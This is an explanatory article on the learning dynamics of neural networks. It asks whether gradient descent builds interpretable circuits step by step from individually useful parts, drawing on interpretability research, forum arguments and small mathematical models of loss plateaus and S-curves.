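# Does gradient descent build circuits out of useful parts? Neural network training compared with evolution

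## Circuits, composition and what a gradient step does

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the network does well on a set of examples. When researchers examine the inside of trained networks, they sometimes find circuits, which are groups of connected weights and units that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve in a photograph. It is not obvious why training should produce anything so orderly. One explanation is that training strengthens whatever already lowers the network's error, without any explicit search for circuits, and finished pieces become inputs to later ones. Biologists explain the eye in much the same way, as the result of many small changes that each helped the animal at the time.

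### Networks, loss and gradient descent

The units of a network, also called neurons, sit in layers. Each unit takes outputs from the previous layer, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Activity in the earlier unit excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a score for each possible label.

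Gradient descent trains a network by lowering its loss, a single number that measures the network's error on its training data. At each step, it calculates for every weight how much the loss would change if only that weight moved by a tiny amount. The list of these numbers is the gradient. Every weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and weights with larger effects move further. The procedure does not explicitly represent circuits or parts. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in general use, estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step.

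### Circuits in an image classifier

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did much to establish the present use of the word "circuit" in *Zoom In*. Working at OpenAI, they went neuron by neuron through InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. Many neurons responded to something a person can name. One family in an early layer responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron in the family responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

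The weights leading into these curve detectors were also interpretable. Where a cruder curve detector feeds a more exact one of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, so the later unit adds up evidence for a matching curve at each point of the arc. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. To test this interpretation, Olah and colleagues used it to set the weights of an artificial copy by hand, and the copy behaved much like the original. Yet, as the follow-up article *Curve Detectors* points out, training scored the network only on image categories, which are many levels of abstraction away from curves.

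Composition means that one circuit uses the output of another as its input. The dog-head detector in InceptionV1, for example, takes input from units that detect eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also keeps two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other. A final set of units responds to heads facing either way. The car detector is simpler and responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top.

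Several later circuits can also use the same part. Olah and colleagues find that curve detectors feed into later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay that summarizes their work, extends the point to simpler parts, noting that the same edge detectors help the network recognize wheels, faces and buildings.

### Composition in language models

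Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its results to those numbers. Some layers consist of ordinary neurons and process each token separately, while others consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates a head's work into two operations. One determines which tokens the head takes information from, by matching a "query" computed at the current token against a "key" computed at each token the head can draw on. The other determines what information the head moves, called the "value".

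Composition here means that a later head uses an earlier head's output, which can alter the later head's queries, keys or values. A transformer with a single layer of attention cannot do this. Elhage and colleagues found that in small two-layer models, composition served mainly to build induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

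In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. They then found the part of one model that closes a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first layer of neurons produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key to locate the opening mark, and the second as its value to distinguish single from double. The signals and the head can't close a string without each other.

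### How much a circuit explains

Researchers define "circuit" differently. Olah and colleagues use the word for any set of features and the weights between them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) define a circuit as the smallest part of a model that is faithful to its behaviour on one task. For example, a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit for this task, they run the model on that sentence but replace the activity on every connection outside the circuit with activity from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. The circuit passes if the model still answers "Mary". Gao and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the circuit must do the task while every other node is frozen at its average value, and the model must fail when they remove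 only the circuit.

Even circuits that pass such tests cover only part of what a network does. Tigges and colleagues accept a circuit that recovers 80 percent of the model's performance on the task, and they note that there is no definitive way to show that a circuit is complete. In InceptionV1, many small connections remained unexplained, and some neurons responded to unrelated things (one to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars). Gorton (2024) later closed part of that gap in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, using sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful combinations of neurons, to find curve detectors that no single neuron had shown. *Deep learning as program synthesis* acknowledges that existing tools usually explain only a small portion of a real language model, although its author believes the rest has structure too.

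The catalogue of known circuits may also make networks look more like assemblies of parts than networks really are, because circuits made of tidy, nameable parts are the easiest to find. Gao and colleagues, for example, chose three tasks to interpret by hand because the tasks seemed simple, and they used networks they had trained to be easy to understand.

### How a weight gets its share of the credit

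Gradient descent needs the effect of each weight on the loss, and most weights sit many layers away from the output. The chain rule of calculus supplies it: when one quantity affects another through intermediate steps, the overall effect is the product of the effects along the way. For a weight on the connection from unit *i* to unit *j*, and a single training example, this gives

effect of the weight on the loss = (output of *i*) × (effect of *j*'s input on the loss).

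The second factor depends on everything downstream of *j*. It is a sum over the units that *j* feeds, and each term includes the weight of the connection to that unit. An edge detector that feeds wheel, face and building detectors therefore gets a contribution from each, and these can add up or cancel. If no later unit uses *j*, the second factor is zero and the weight does not change. The gradient averages the product of the two factors over the batch, so a weight changes steadily in one direction only if, across many examples, *i* tends to be active when raising (or lowering) *j*'s activity would reduce the loss.

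A network with two weights in series is enough to show the consequences. It multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, so an input of 1 gives the output *ab*. If the correct output is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − *ab*)², then by the chain rule the push on the first weight is (1 − *ab*)*b* and the push on the second is (1 − *ab*)*a*. A positive push means that the step raises the weight.

| *a* | *b* | Push on *a* | Push on *b* |
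|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.4975 |
| 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.01005 | 0.5025 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *b* is near zero, *a* gets almost no push, although a larger *a* would be useful in the finished network. When *b* is slightly negative, the step moves *a* the wrong way. In both cases *b* gets a strong push, because *a* already passes something on. With a step size of 0.1, *b* goes from 0.01 to about 0.06 in one step, which makes the next push on *a* nearly six times as large. So gradient descent can strengthen the connection from a half-formed part, and then improve the part through that connection. If both weights are tiny, each gets only a weak push and the loss hardly falls for many steps, which researchers call a plateau. If both are exactly zero, neither ever moves, which is one reason training starts from random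 values.

The same holds in larger networks. The author's reply to a reader of *Deep learning as program synthesis* explains that the chain rule gives a zero gradient along any direction in which the weights can change without changing the network's behaviour, and a near-zero gradient close to such a direction. Depth can weaken the gradient further. The encyclopedia article *Vanishing gradient problem* describes a related case, in which the fixed functions inside the units have slopes below one. These slopes multiply, so the gradient shrinks exponentially as it passes back to the front layers.

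The gradient measures how a small change in a weight would affect the loss, given the current values of all the other weights. The step does not depend on what the weight could contribute to a circuit that does not yet exist.

### The puzzle

A working circuit needs many weights to be right together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine connections in the quotation-mark circuit must fall within the correct tenth of its range. A random draw would then succeed, on average, once in a billion tries. That circuit is very small, and Gao and colleagues found that circuits for their tasks were about sixteen times larger in ordinary transformers than in sparse ones with a similar loss. A circuit with sixteen times as many connections would have 144, and the chance would fall to one in 10^144.

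These figures overstate the difficulty, probably by a lot. Any of thousands of neurons could have served as the quote detector. In the two-weight network, doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the output unchanged, so the solutions form a curve rather than a single point. Only measurement can show how large a share of weight space implements a given circuit. Gradient descent does not choose weights at random, but it can use only the slope of the loss at the current weights, which looks like just as serious a handicap.

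Gradient descent sometimes learns a more elaborate circuit than the task seems to require. Detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would have been a passable way to recognize dogs, so Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent could learn the separate left and right pathways. *Deep learning as program synthesis* addresses the more general question of why such a short-sighted method finds good solutions at all. It suggests that simpler programs lie along the paths to more complex ones, so that training builds step by step, though the author calls this speculative.

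### Three questions to keep apart

"Training builds circuits out of useful parts" bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately.

Testing whether parts form before wholes requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. An eye detector sits in an earlier layer than the dog-head detector it feeds, but that does not necessarily mean it formed earlier in training.

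A part of a circuit could form long before the whole and still not reduce the loss until the whole is in place. Testing whether a part is useful when it forms requires measuring its contribution at that point in training. The part may also be useful at first for something other than its final role. For example, a fur detector might help tell cats from cars well before any dog-head unit uses it.

Tracing weights, or disabling a part and seeing what fails, can show that one circuit depends on another. Most of the evidence from InceptionV1 is of this kind, and it comes from a network that had finished training, so it doesn't show which circuit formed first. It fits equally well with eye detectors that formed first and were useful from the start, and with eye detectors and dog-head detectors that developed together, each increasing the other's gradient, as *a* and *b* do once both have moved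 away from zero.

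## The argument that circuits are reinforced, not searched for

The idea that training builds circuits out of useful parts comes mostly from essays and forum posts rather than papers. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A circuit that serves many training examples gets stronger faster than a circuit that serves few.
2. A complex circuit can begin as a partial structure that already lowers the loss, and each later addition can lower it further.
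3. Training almost never reaches a circuit that has no such series of useful steps leading to it.
4. Circuits with parts in common lie close together in the space of possible weights, so a finished circuit gives training a short way to more complex ones.
5. Training can replace a working circuit with a better one without making the network worse in between.

If all five premises hold, training does not have to search for circuits. Trained networks contain the circuits they do because a series of steps, each useful on its own, leads to them. This route-based explanation competes with volume-based explanations, in which training finds a structure because a large share of all weight settings implement it. Some of the five premises are better supported than others.

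### Circuits that serve many examples

Quintin Pope (2022) argues in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that every training example pushes the network towards circuits that do well on that example. A circuit that gives the right answer on many examples therefore gets more pushes than one that works on a single example. Narrow circuits are easier to form, so they come first, but Pope expects the broader ones to overtake them.

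His example is a network that has to memorize two input-output pairs. It could use two attention heads, one for each pair. Each head's query and key would detect one input, and the head would then write the answer to it. Or a single head could detect either input and write the correct answer. Each separate head gets stronger only on its own example, while the shared head gets stronger on both. Between those examples, training on others tends to weaken a circuit (catastrophic forgetting is the severe form), and the shared head gets twice as many chances to recover.

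Whether the shared head replaces the single-purpose heads depends on the rate of wear. Suppose 100 training examples come up equally often, and a head gains 1 unit of strength whenever an example it helps with comes up and loses *d* units whenever any other example does. Over 100 steps, a single-purpose head changes by 1 − 99*d* and the shared head by 2 − 98*d*. The single-purpose head shrinks if *d* is above about 0.010, and the shared head only if *d* is above about 0.020. Between those two values, the shared head survives and the single-purpose heads disappear. With no wear, every head would keep growing, and the shared one would grow faster. Pope accordingly gives a large role to the randomness of SGD and to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. He suspects both do more damage to narrow circuits than to broad ones.

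Pope calls the shared head more "general", meaning only that it serves more training examples. Both layouts memorize, and he expects both to fail on new inputs, so the frequency argument does not by itself explain why networks succeed on new inputs. Pope also used the argument to explain grokking, a network's late jump to correct answers on new inputs, but Rohin Shah disputed that explanation in the comments.

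Even for training examples, the number of examples a head serves only roughly predicts how strongly training reinforces it. The chain rule gives each weight its own gradient, so the shared head gets double the push only on weights that both examples use, and only if both push those weights in the same direction. If the head contains two separate detectors, the weights that recognize the first input get no gradient from the second example, just as if they were in a separate head. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues base their account in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* on this kind of overlap. They propose that shared gradients lead to shared solutions, which then generalize, and report that this helps explain how circuits emerge in large language models.

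With the loss that most classifiers and language models use, each example pushes up the score of its right answer in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to wrong answers. A thousand examples whose right answers already have probability 0.999 exert a total push of 1, while ten examples at probability 0.5 exert a total push of 5. A circuit for rare, unsolved cases can therefore grow faster than a circuit for common, solved ones. *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions* describes a pattern in which frequently useful features grow fast early in training and weaker ones starve. This may be partly because little push is left for the weaker features once the strong ones have removed most of the error.

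Pope had not tested his hypothesis when he published it. About two weeks later, answering a question from Hebbar (2022) in *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?*, he wrote that he wasn't certain it was correct. He suggested some tests. In one, researchers would find the neurons most responsible for a network's outputs at successive checkpoints and delete them. If broad circuits take over during training, deletions at later checkpoints should damage more of the network's predictions. But Pope conceded that this result would not show that frequency caused the takeover, and he wasn't sure how to test that.

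### Craters and valleys

Frequency affects how fast a circuit grows once it does something useful. But a circuit with many parts may do nothing useful until several of them are in place, and in that case it's unclear how the circuit starts to form.

kh, a user of the online forum LessWrong, takes up this problem in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* (2024). On kh's view, the chance that training reaches a structure depends heavily on whether a sequence of local moves, each useful on its own, leads to it. kh claims that the structures found in practice are overwhelmingly ones with such a path, and that other structures of similar complexity hardly ever appear. The evolution of the eye is one of kh's examples.

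Another is a picture of the loss as the height of a landscape, where each position stands for the values of two weights. The landscape has two craters that are alike, except that a valley slopes down into one of them. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. It falls into the isolated crater only if both weights start nearly right. It can reach the crater with the valley if only one weight starts right, because that puts it in the valley, and the slope of the valley floor then corrects the second weight.

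Suppose the plane is 10 units on each side and each crater is 1 unit by 1 unit. The valley is 1 unit wide and runs the full length of the plane, and the rest of the ground is flat. Then 1 percent of starting points lead to the isolated crater, and 10 percent lead to the crater with the valley.

The gap grows quickly as structures get larger. For a structure that needs *k* weights to be right, kh expects an isolated crater to catch exponentially fewer starting points than a crater with a valley that requires only half of the weights. That crater, in turn, should catch exponentially fewer than one with a whole series of valleys, each requiring slightly more weights than the last. In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, researchers from SERI MATS, a 2023 research programme, make a similar point about guessing. It is exponentially harder to guess 20 parameters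 correctly than to guess 10 parameters twice. If each guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the averages are:

| How the 20 parameters come right | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| All 20 at once | 10^20 |
| 10, then the other 10 | 2 × 10^10 |
| 5 at a time | 400,000 |
| One at a time | 200 |

These savings depend on keeping the first parameters in place while guessing the rest. Gradient descent keeps them in place only if they already lower the loss, so each step has to be useful on its own.

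kh also notes that the ground close to the bottom of the two craters can look the same. If so, studying a finished network and the weight settings right around it may not reveal how easy the network was to reach. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who responded to the note on the chat service Discord, agrees that networks learn circuits incrementally. He is more optimistic, though, that researchers can identify measurable features of the loss landscape that control the process.

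The exponential claim is plausible, but kh has not proved it. kh says it should hold under "a reasonable way to make things precise", and the numbers above depend on flat ground around the isolated crater. Real loss landscapes usually slope at least a little. The two-weight network, for example, eventually leaves its plateau even when both weights start at 0.01. Parts that depend on each other may therefore take longer to train without requiring a lucky start. Theorists have made the idea more precise for some simple tasks using leap complexity, which measures the largest number of new inputs a learner must combine at once.

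As evidence that training misses good solutions, kh cites experiments in which researchers train a network and find a small subnetwork that does well on its own. They then delete the rest and retrain the subnetwork from new random weights. As kh recalls, the loss ends up much worse, even though the subnetwork could do better with different weights. So training can fail to find a good solution that exists, and the starting weights affect whether it succeeds. The experiments don't show that the original training reached its good solution through individually useful steps.

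The circuit that contains an induction head is an apparent counterexample. It has two parts, the induction head and an earlier head that deals with previous tokens. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* relays an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that each part lowers the loss only if the other is present. Taken literally, this means the first part to form would bring no benefit. But random initial weights might supply a weak version of one head, which could make the other slightly useful. Only measurements during training can settle whether that happens.

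Different training runs tend to end with similar losses, and kh explains how this could happen even if training doesn't always find the best available weights. Suppose a network could learn any of 10,000 independent structures, each with probability 0.7. Every run would then learn about 7,000 of them, give or take 50 or so, and the losses would be close even though each run learned a different set.

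kh reports being about 95 percent confident in a typical claim in the note, but only within a way of thinking about circuits that is "probably silly". To improve on it, kh would like theorists to work from more than ten well-understood toy models, and puts the current number at "maybe 1.3".

### Circuits that change one another's payoff

The craters represent one structure at a time, whereas a real network forms many circuits in parallel. kh acknowledges this and compares the circuits to an ecology. Each circuit might have its own "effective loss", which depends on the overall loss and on the other circuits present at the time.

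In a toy calculation from *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior*, a circuit lowers the loss only a tenth as much if an equally good circuit has already formed. The network has to pick one of ten labels and can form two circuits for the task. Each circuit identifies the right label with certainty in 90 percent of cases and gives no information in the rest, and the two fail independently. With neither circuit, the network gives every label equal probability and has a loss of about 2.30. Either circuit alone brings the loss down to 0.23, and both together bring it down to 0.023. The first circuit to form therefore lowers the loss by about 2.07, and the second by only 0.21.

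Other circuits can also make a circuit more useful, as when a car detector starts using a wheel detector. Simplified models of training often omit this. For example, *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* treats a network as a collection of circuits that are each on or off, and explicitly leaves out how later circuits depend on earlier ones. That may be good enough when two circuits duplicate each other's work, but not when one builds on the other.

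This makes the premise that the steps are useful harder to state, because whether a step is useful depends on what else the network contains at that moment. A valley may therefore appear or disappear during training.

### Short paths between related programs

The crater picture also assumes that valleys exist. In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Zach Furman suggests why valleys might lead to complex circuits in particular. He uses "program" to mean a computation made of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs.

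He splits the loss into two stages. The weights determine the network's outputs, and then a simple formula measures how far those outputs are from the right answers. The formula is convex, or bowl-shaped, so if the outputs move in a straight line from their present values to better ones, the loss never rises above its starting value. Any obstacle must therefore come from the first stage, where there may be no way to change the weights that moves the outputs along that line.

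Furman hypothesizes that networks do provide fairly direct paths between programs that share structure. A network that has learned one program could then reach a related, more complex one without its loss increasing, and gradient descent would never have to try programs at random. The idea is speculative and, as Furman acknowledges, imprecise. Nobody has yet defined what it means for two programs in a network to be adjacent.

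Even if a downhill path exists, gradient descent may not take it. Suppose that in the two-weight network *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.5, so that the output is −0.25 when it should be 1. Raising *a* to 2 while leaving *b* alone would lower the loss all the way. But gradient descent changes both weights at once, raising *a* and lowering *b* by equal amounts until both are close to zero, where their gradients are small. If their starting magnitudes differed even slightly, training would escape, but only after a plateau.

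Some short programs seem to have no path that training can usefully follow. For example, a pseudorandom function is a compact program whose outputs look random to any efficient test. A large enough network can contain one in its weights, but Furman points out in a reply to a reader that training cannot find it in a reasonable time, because a method that could would also break cryptography. The hypothesis must therefore explain which programs have short paths leading to them, since being compact is not enough.

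If related circuits are close together, the order of a network's training material should matter. Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) used knowledge of circuits to design a curriculum, a planned sequence of training material, for efficient learning in a controlled setting. This fits Furman's hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, since a curriculum could help in other ways, such as by giving the network stronger gradients early on.

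### Collections of shallow circuits

Training may not produce an elegant result even if it takes the nearest useful step each time. The low-hanging fruit researchers compare training to picking whichever fruit is easiest to reach. Once a network has a strategy that works fairly well, refining it is usually easier than starting on a completely different one, even if the different one would end up simpler. They therefore expect networks to contain many shallow circuits and rules of thumb working side by side rather than a single neat algorithm. Training is much more likely to produce two 10-parameter circuits that each lower the loss than one indivisible 20-parameter circuit. The researchers add that how easily a circuit is learned depends on the shape of the surrounding loss landscape as well as the number of parameters.

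This view predicts that a network with two comparably difficult ways to solve a task will learn both. To test this, the researchers made images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, where both always indicated the same label. Either was enough to identify the label, but the network learned to use both at comparable rates. The researchers then shifted the trained weights in a direction that disabled the pattern circuit and left the digit circuit working. They had expected to find such a direction in which the loss stayed the same, but the loss rose. This means that the valley for each circuit in the loss landscape slopes, so a network that has learned one circuit can still reduce its loss by learning the other. If the valley floor were flat, training would have stopped after the network learned the first circuit.

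Their other experiment fits the view less well. They trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. These networks form several circuits, each supplying part of the information needed for the answer. If training always made the next easiest improvement, the circuits should appear one by one at random intervals. The circuits did form in sequence, but two or three often appeared at or near the same time. The researchers had no worked-out explanation for this.

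A preference for shallow circuits doesn't limit networks to shallow computations. Once enough parallel circuits exist, new ones can use their outputs, and repeating this many times could produce a long sequential algorithm. A commenter on *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* similarly argues that if every shallow circuit is like a logic gate, combinations of them can carry out arbitrary programs. Describing a language model as a collection of shallow circuits is therefore not very informative without saying how many of them feed into one another.

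Pope starts from nearly the same premise but expects a different outcome. He thinks shallow circuits merge into slightly broader ones, which then merge again. In modular arithmetic, he thinks this continues until a single circuit does the whole task. The disagreement is largely about what happens to circuits that already work.

### Replacing a circuit that already works

A reader of Pope's post objected that merging circuits should run into a barrier, as the growth of grains in metal does. A piece of metal usually consists of many small crystals, or grains. A single large crystal would have less energy, yet many metals never form one, even over geological time, because moving an atom out of its grain first requires energy. Similarly, removing a narrow circuit that contributes to right answers raises the loss, even if something better could eventually replace it. The reader also compared two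 designs for a multiplier on a chip, one that uses a long cascade of adders and one that uses the faster Karatsuba method. The reader could not see how to turn the first into the second through small changes without passing through versions that work worse than either.

A reply in the thread disputed the barrier. A large network has so many weights that some direction will almost always weaken the old circuit and strengthen the new one without really hurting the loss. For example, a network could contain both multipliers and blend their outputs, with a share *s* for the first:

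output = *s* × cascade(*x*, *y*) + (1 − *s*) × Karatsuba(*x*, *y*).

As *s* goes from 1 to 0, the network fades one algorithm out and the other in. This works only if the network is large enough for the two to use separate weights.

The objector was not convinced that having many weights is enough, because training makes the weights depend on one another. A memory chip has millions of connections, and changing any one of them makes the chip worse, although adding a whole row and removing a column might improve it. The objector also said that fading only removes one of two circuits that already exist.

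The objector is right on that last point. If both multipliers give correct answers, the blend is correct for every value of *s*. The loss therefore has no barrier along *s*, but it has no slope to move *s* in either direction. The formula also contains nothing that would build the second multiplier. While *s* equals 1, the output doesn't depend on the Karatsuba weights, so they receive no gradient. Even according to the reply, two multiplication algorithms were unlikely to develop side by side spontaneously. The reply describes selection between two finished circuits but doesn't explain how they were built.

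It is easier to imagine training building a new circuit if the old one makes mistakes. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the old circuit gives 0.9. A half-formed circuit that gives 0.5 would make the blend worse, so training reduces its share. A half-formed circuit that gives 2 is further from the right answer, but giving it a share of one eleventh makes the blend exactly right. Training therefore increases its share from zero, and then starts adjusting its weights too. These adjustments make the new circuit better at correcting the old one, but not necessarily a better replacement for it. While the blend is still below 1, they even raise the new circuit's output above 2, further from the right answer. The network will probably keep both circuits unless something other than the error on the training examples, such as weight decay, removes the old one.

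## Small models in which parts are useful only together

Small mathematical models let us calculate how long training takes to build a circuit whose parts are useless until all of them are in place, and how much faster training would be if each part were slightly useful on its own.

### How long training takes when no part works alone

The two-weight network extends to a chain of *k* weights whose output *p* is their product. The loss is again ½(1 − *p*)². If any weight is zero, the output is zero whatever the others are, so no weight is useful without the rest.

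Suppose every weight starts at 0.01 and training is continuous with rate 1, so that each weight moves at a speed equal to its push. Weights that start equal get equal pushes and stay equal, so a single equation covers them all:

speed of each weight *w* = (1 − *w*^k) × *w*^(k − 1).

By the chain rule, the last factor is the product of the other weights. At the start of training, it is 1 for a single weight, 0.01 for a chain of two and 0.0001 for a chain of three.

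Integrating gives the time until *p* reaches 0.5. With one weight, the error shrinks exponentially from 0.99 to 0.5, which takes ln(0.99/0.5), or about 0.7 units of time. With two, *p* grows at the rate 2*p*(1 − *p*), and going from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes ½ ln(9,999), or about 4.6. With three, each weight *w* grows at a rate close to *w*² while *p* is small, so *w* is close to 1/(100 − *t*) at time *t*. The exact integral gives about 99 units of time.

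| Weights in the chain | Wait if all start at 0.01 | Wait if all start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

From three weights on, each extra weight multiplies the wait by a large factor that depends on how small the weights are at the start. This resembles the exponential penalty that kh expected for isolated craters, but here the penalty is a longer wait rather than a lower chance of success.

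The weights grow faster and faster throughout the plateau, but the loss hardly moves until they are all fairly large, because it depends on their product. In the chain of three, each weight has grown tenfold by time 90, from 0.01 to 0.1, but the output is still only 0.001 and the loss has fallen by 0.2 percent. The output then gets halfway to the right answer in only about 9 more units of time.

### What a small individual benefit changes

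Adding a constant push of 0.01 to each of the three weights represents a small benefit that each part brings on its own. This push is about a hundredth of the push that a weight gets at the start when it works alone. With it, the speed becomes 0.01 + (1 − *w*³)*w*², and the wait falls from 99 to about 14.

Nearly all of the time saving comes early. The weights take 90 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 without the extra push and about 7 with it, because at the start the extra push is a hundred times as strong as the push from working together. The two pushes are equal when the weights reach 0.1, and after that the push from working together is stronger. If only one of the three weights gets the extra push, the wait is about 26, compared with 99 if none does. A single part with a use of its own can therefore speed up the whole circuit, because as its weight grows, the pushes on the other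 two get stronger.

An individual benefit can also correct a weight that starts with the wrong sign. Without that benefit, if one weight starts at −0.01 and the other two at 0.01, all three shrink towards zero, just as two weights of opposite sign do. The extra push it provides carries the negative weight past zero after about one unit of time.

With weight decay, small individual benefits can determine whether a circuit forms at all, as well as how soon. Suppose decay shrinks each weight at a rate of 0.02 times its size. If the weights in the chain of three start at 0.01, each gets a joint push of 0.0001 upwards and a decay of 0.0002 downwards, so the chain fades away. It can form only if the weights start above roughly 0.02, which again requires luck. With the extra push of 0.01, the same chain forms in about 15 units of time.

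In this calculation, the extra push from a part's individual benefit always moves its weights toward the values the later circuit needs, which is the favorable case. A real part may be useful for something that moves its weights away from those values, and the individual benefit would then delay the circuit or prevent it.

### Learning a table from two lists

In *Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves* (2022), Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris study a more complex version of the two-weight case. An S-curve is a loss curve that stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly and then levels off. They argue that at least some S-curves come from tasks where several components must be close to their best values at the same time.

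In their simplest model with this property, the network has to reproduce a table of numbers. Two lists of numbers, or vectors, ***u*** and ***v*** generate the whole target table: the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number in ***u*** times the *j*th number in ***v***. Mathematicians call this a matrix of rank 1. The network makes its own table in the same way from two adjustable vectors, ***x*** and ***y***, and the loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the tables. Under continuous gradient descent,

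speed of ***x*** = (***v*** · ***y***) ***u*** − |***y***|² ***x***

speed of ***y*** = (***u*** · ***x***) ***v*** − |***x***|² ***y***.

The dot stands for the overlap between two vectors (multiply matching entries and add up the products), and |***y***|² is the squared length of ***y***. In the equation for ***x***, the first term adds more of the correct vector ***u***, at a rate that depends on how well ***y*** already matches ***v***. The second term shrinks all of ***x***, including the part that is correct.

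Two random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. With 100 entries, a random ***x*** typically has about 1 percent of its squared length along ***u***, and the other 99 percent is irrelevant to the task. The shrinking term therefore dominates at first. The irrelevant components decay, and the loss falls a little because the network stops adding wrong numbers to the table. The loss then plateaus while the correct components grow but are still too small to lower it noticeably. Each speeds up the growth of the other, and once they are large enough, the loss drops quickly and levels off.

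Jermyn and Shlegeris describe the early decay as roughly exponential. This holds only while the vector causing the decay keeps its length. As both vectors get shorter, the decay slows.

Once the irrelevant components are gone, the model reduces to the two-weight network. Let ***u*** and ***v*** be unit vectors, and let *a* and *b* be the components of ***x*** along ***u*** and of ***y*** along ***v***. Then *a* changes at the rate (1 − *ab*)*b*, the same as the first weight in that network. The vector model also describes how the useful signal emerges from a much larger amount of random material.

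### Higher ranks

A table of higher rank is a sum of several rank-1 tables, and the network has one pair of vectors for each. Jermyn and Shlegeris compared ranks using vectors with 100 entries. The loss still had a plateau at rank 10, but at rank 100, the maximum, it went straight from an exponential fall into a slower decline.

Their explanation is that with more pairs, a random vector has more chances to start near one of the targets. At full rank the random vectors together cover every direction, so each target gets a useful signal from the beginning. The network also learns different pairs at different times, so the many separate drops blend into a smooth curve. They conclude that lower rank means a longer plateau, but they also report a longer plateau at rank 10 than in their lower-rank examples, so the relation is probably not that simple.

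In some of the higher-rank runs, the match between a learned vector and its target rose temporarily. Jermyn's best guess is that two learned vectors sometimes grow towards the same target, and one of them later turns towards a target that no learned vector matches yet. He found a pair that behaved this way in one rank-4 run. If the guess is right, part of the growth during a plateau is in components that later switch targets.

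### A simplified attention head

Jermyn and Shlegeris built their model with attention heads in mind, because a head works well only if its queries, keys and values are all nearly right. They represent a head with four matrices. The product of two of them determines which positions the head attends to, and the product of the other two determines what information it moves from those positions. Their loss compares the whole head with a target head. They leave out the softmax, the step that turns match scores into proportions, and call the resulting loss "totally artificial".

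The useful push on either half of the head is proportional to the overlap between the other half and its target. At the start this overlap is close to zero, so the push is weak, as in the rank-1 model. The overlap can also be negative, and then the push points away from the target. Training can still succeed, because a head has many equivalent forms. For example, flipping the signs of two of its matrices leaves its output unchanged. A random start is therefore probably near some valid version, and training moves towards that version once the signs agree. In the rank-2 experiment, the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly.

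This makes it plausible that a head could form, given enough time, even if neither half is useful on its own. It doesn't establish that heads in language models form this way. Induction heads appear abruptly, which is compatible with this account but may have other explanations.

### Other losses and other training methods

In the comments under the post, a reader asked about cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Jermyn tried it and found two plateaus at rank 2. At rank 10 he had trouble getting the network to the best solution, and at full rank the loss behaved as before.

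Adam, a training method widely used for language models, divides the push on each weight by a running measure of how large recent pushes on that weight have been. With Adam, the plateau returned in the full-rank case. Jermyn also saw more bumps than with SGD and suggested that Adam might make the vectors compete more. Another commenter warned against reading much into single runs, because the number of bumps could easily vary with the random starting weights. Jermyn replied that he had seen the difference across several starts, but agreed that he had not studied it quantitatively. The same commenter ran the rank-1 task with a version of Adam that includes weight decay, which seemed only to speed up training.

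Adam also changes the result of the product calculation considerably. If a weight's gradient keeps its direction and has no noise, Adam moves the weight by about the same amount at every step, however small the gradient is. With steps of 0.01, the chain of one weight would need about 49 steps to get halfway, the chain of two about 70 and the chain of three about 78, so the enormous difference between two and three weights disappears. Real training uses random batches, which add noise. If the noise is much larger than the useful part of the gradient, Adam's steps in the useful direction become small again. The length of a real plateau therefore depends on the noise and the training method as well as on the number of parts that are useful only together.

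### Deep linear networks

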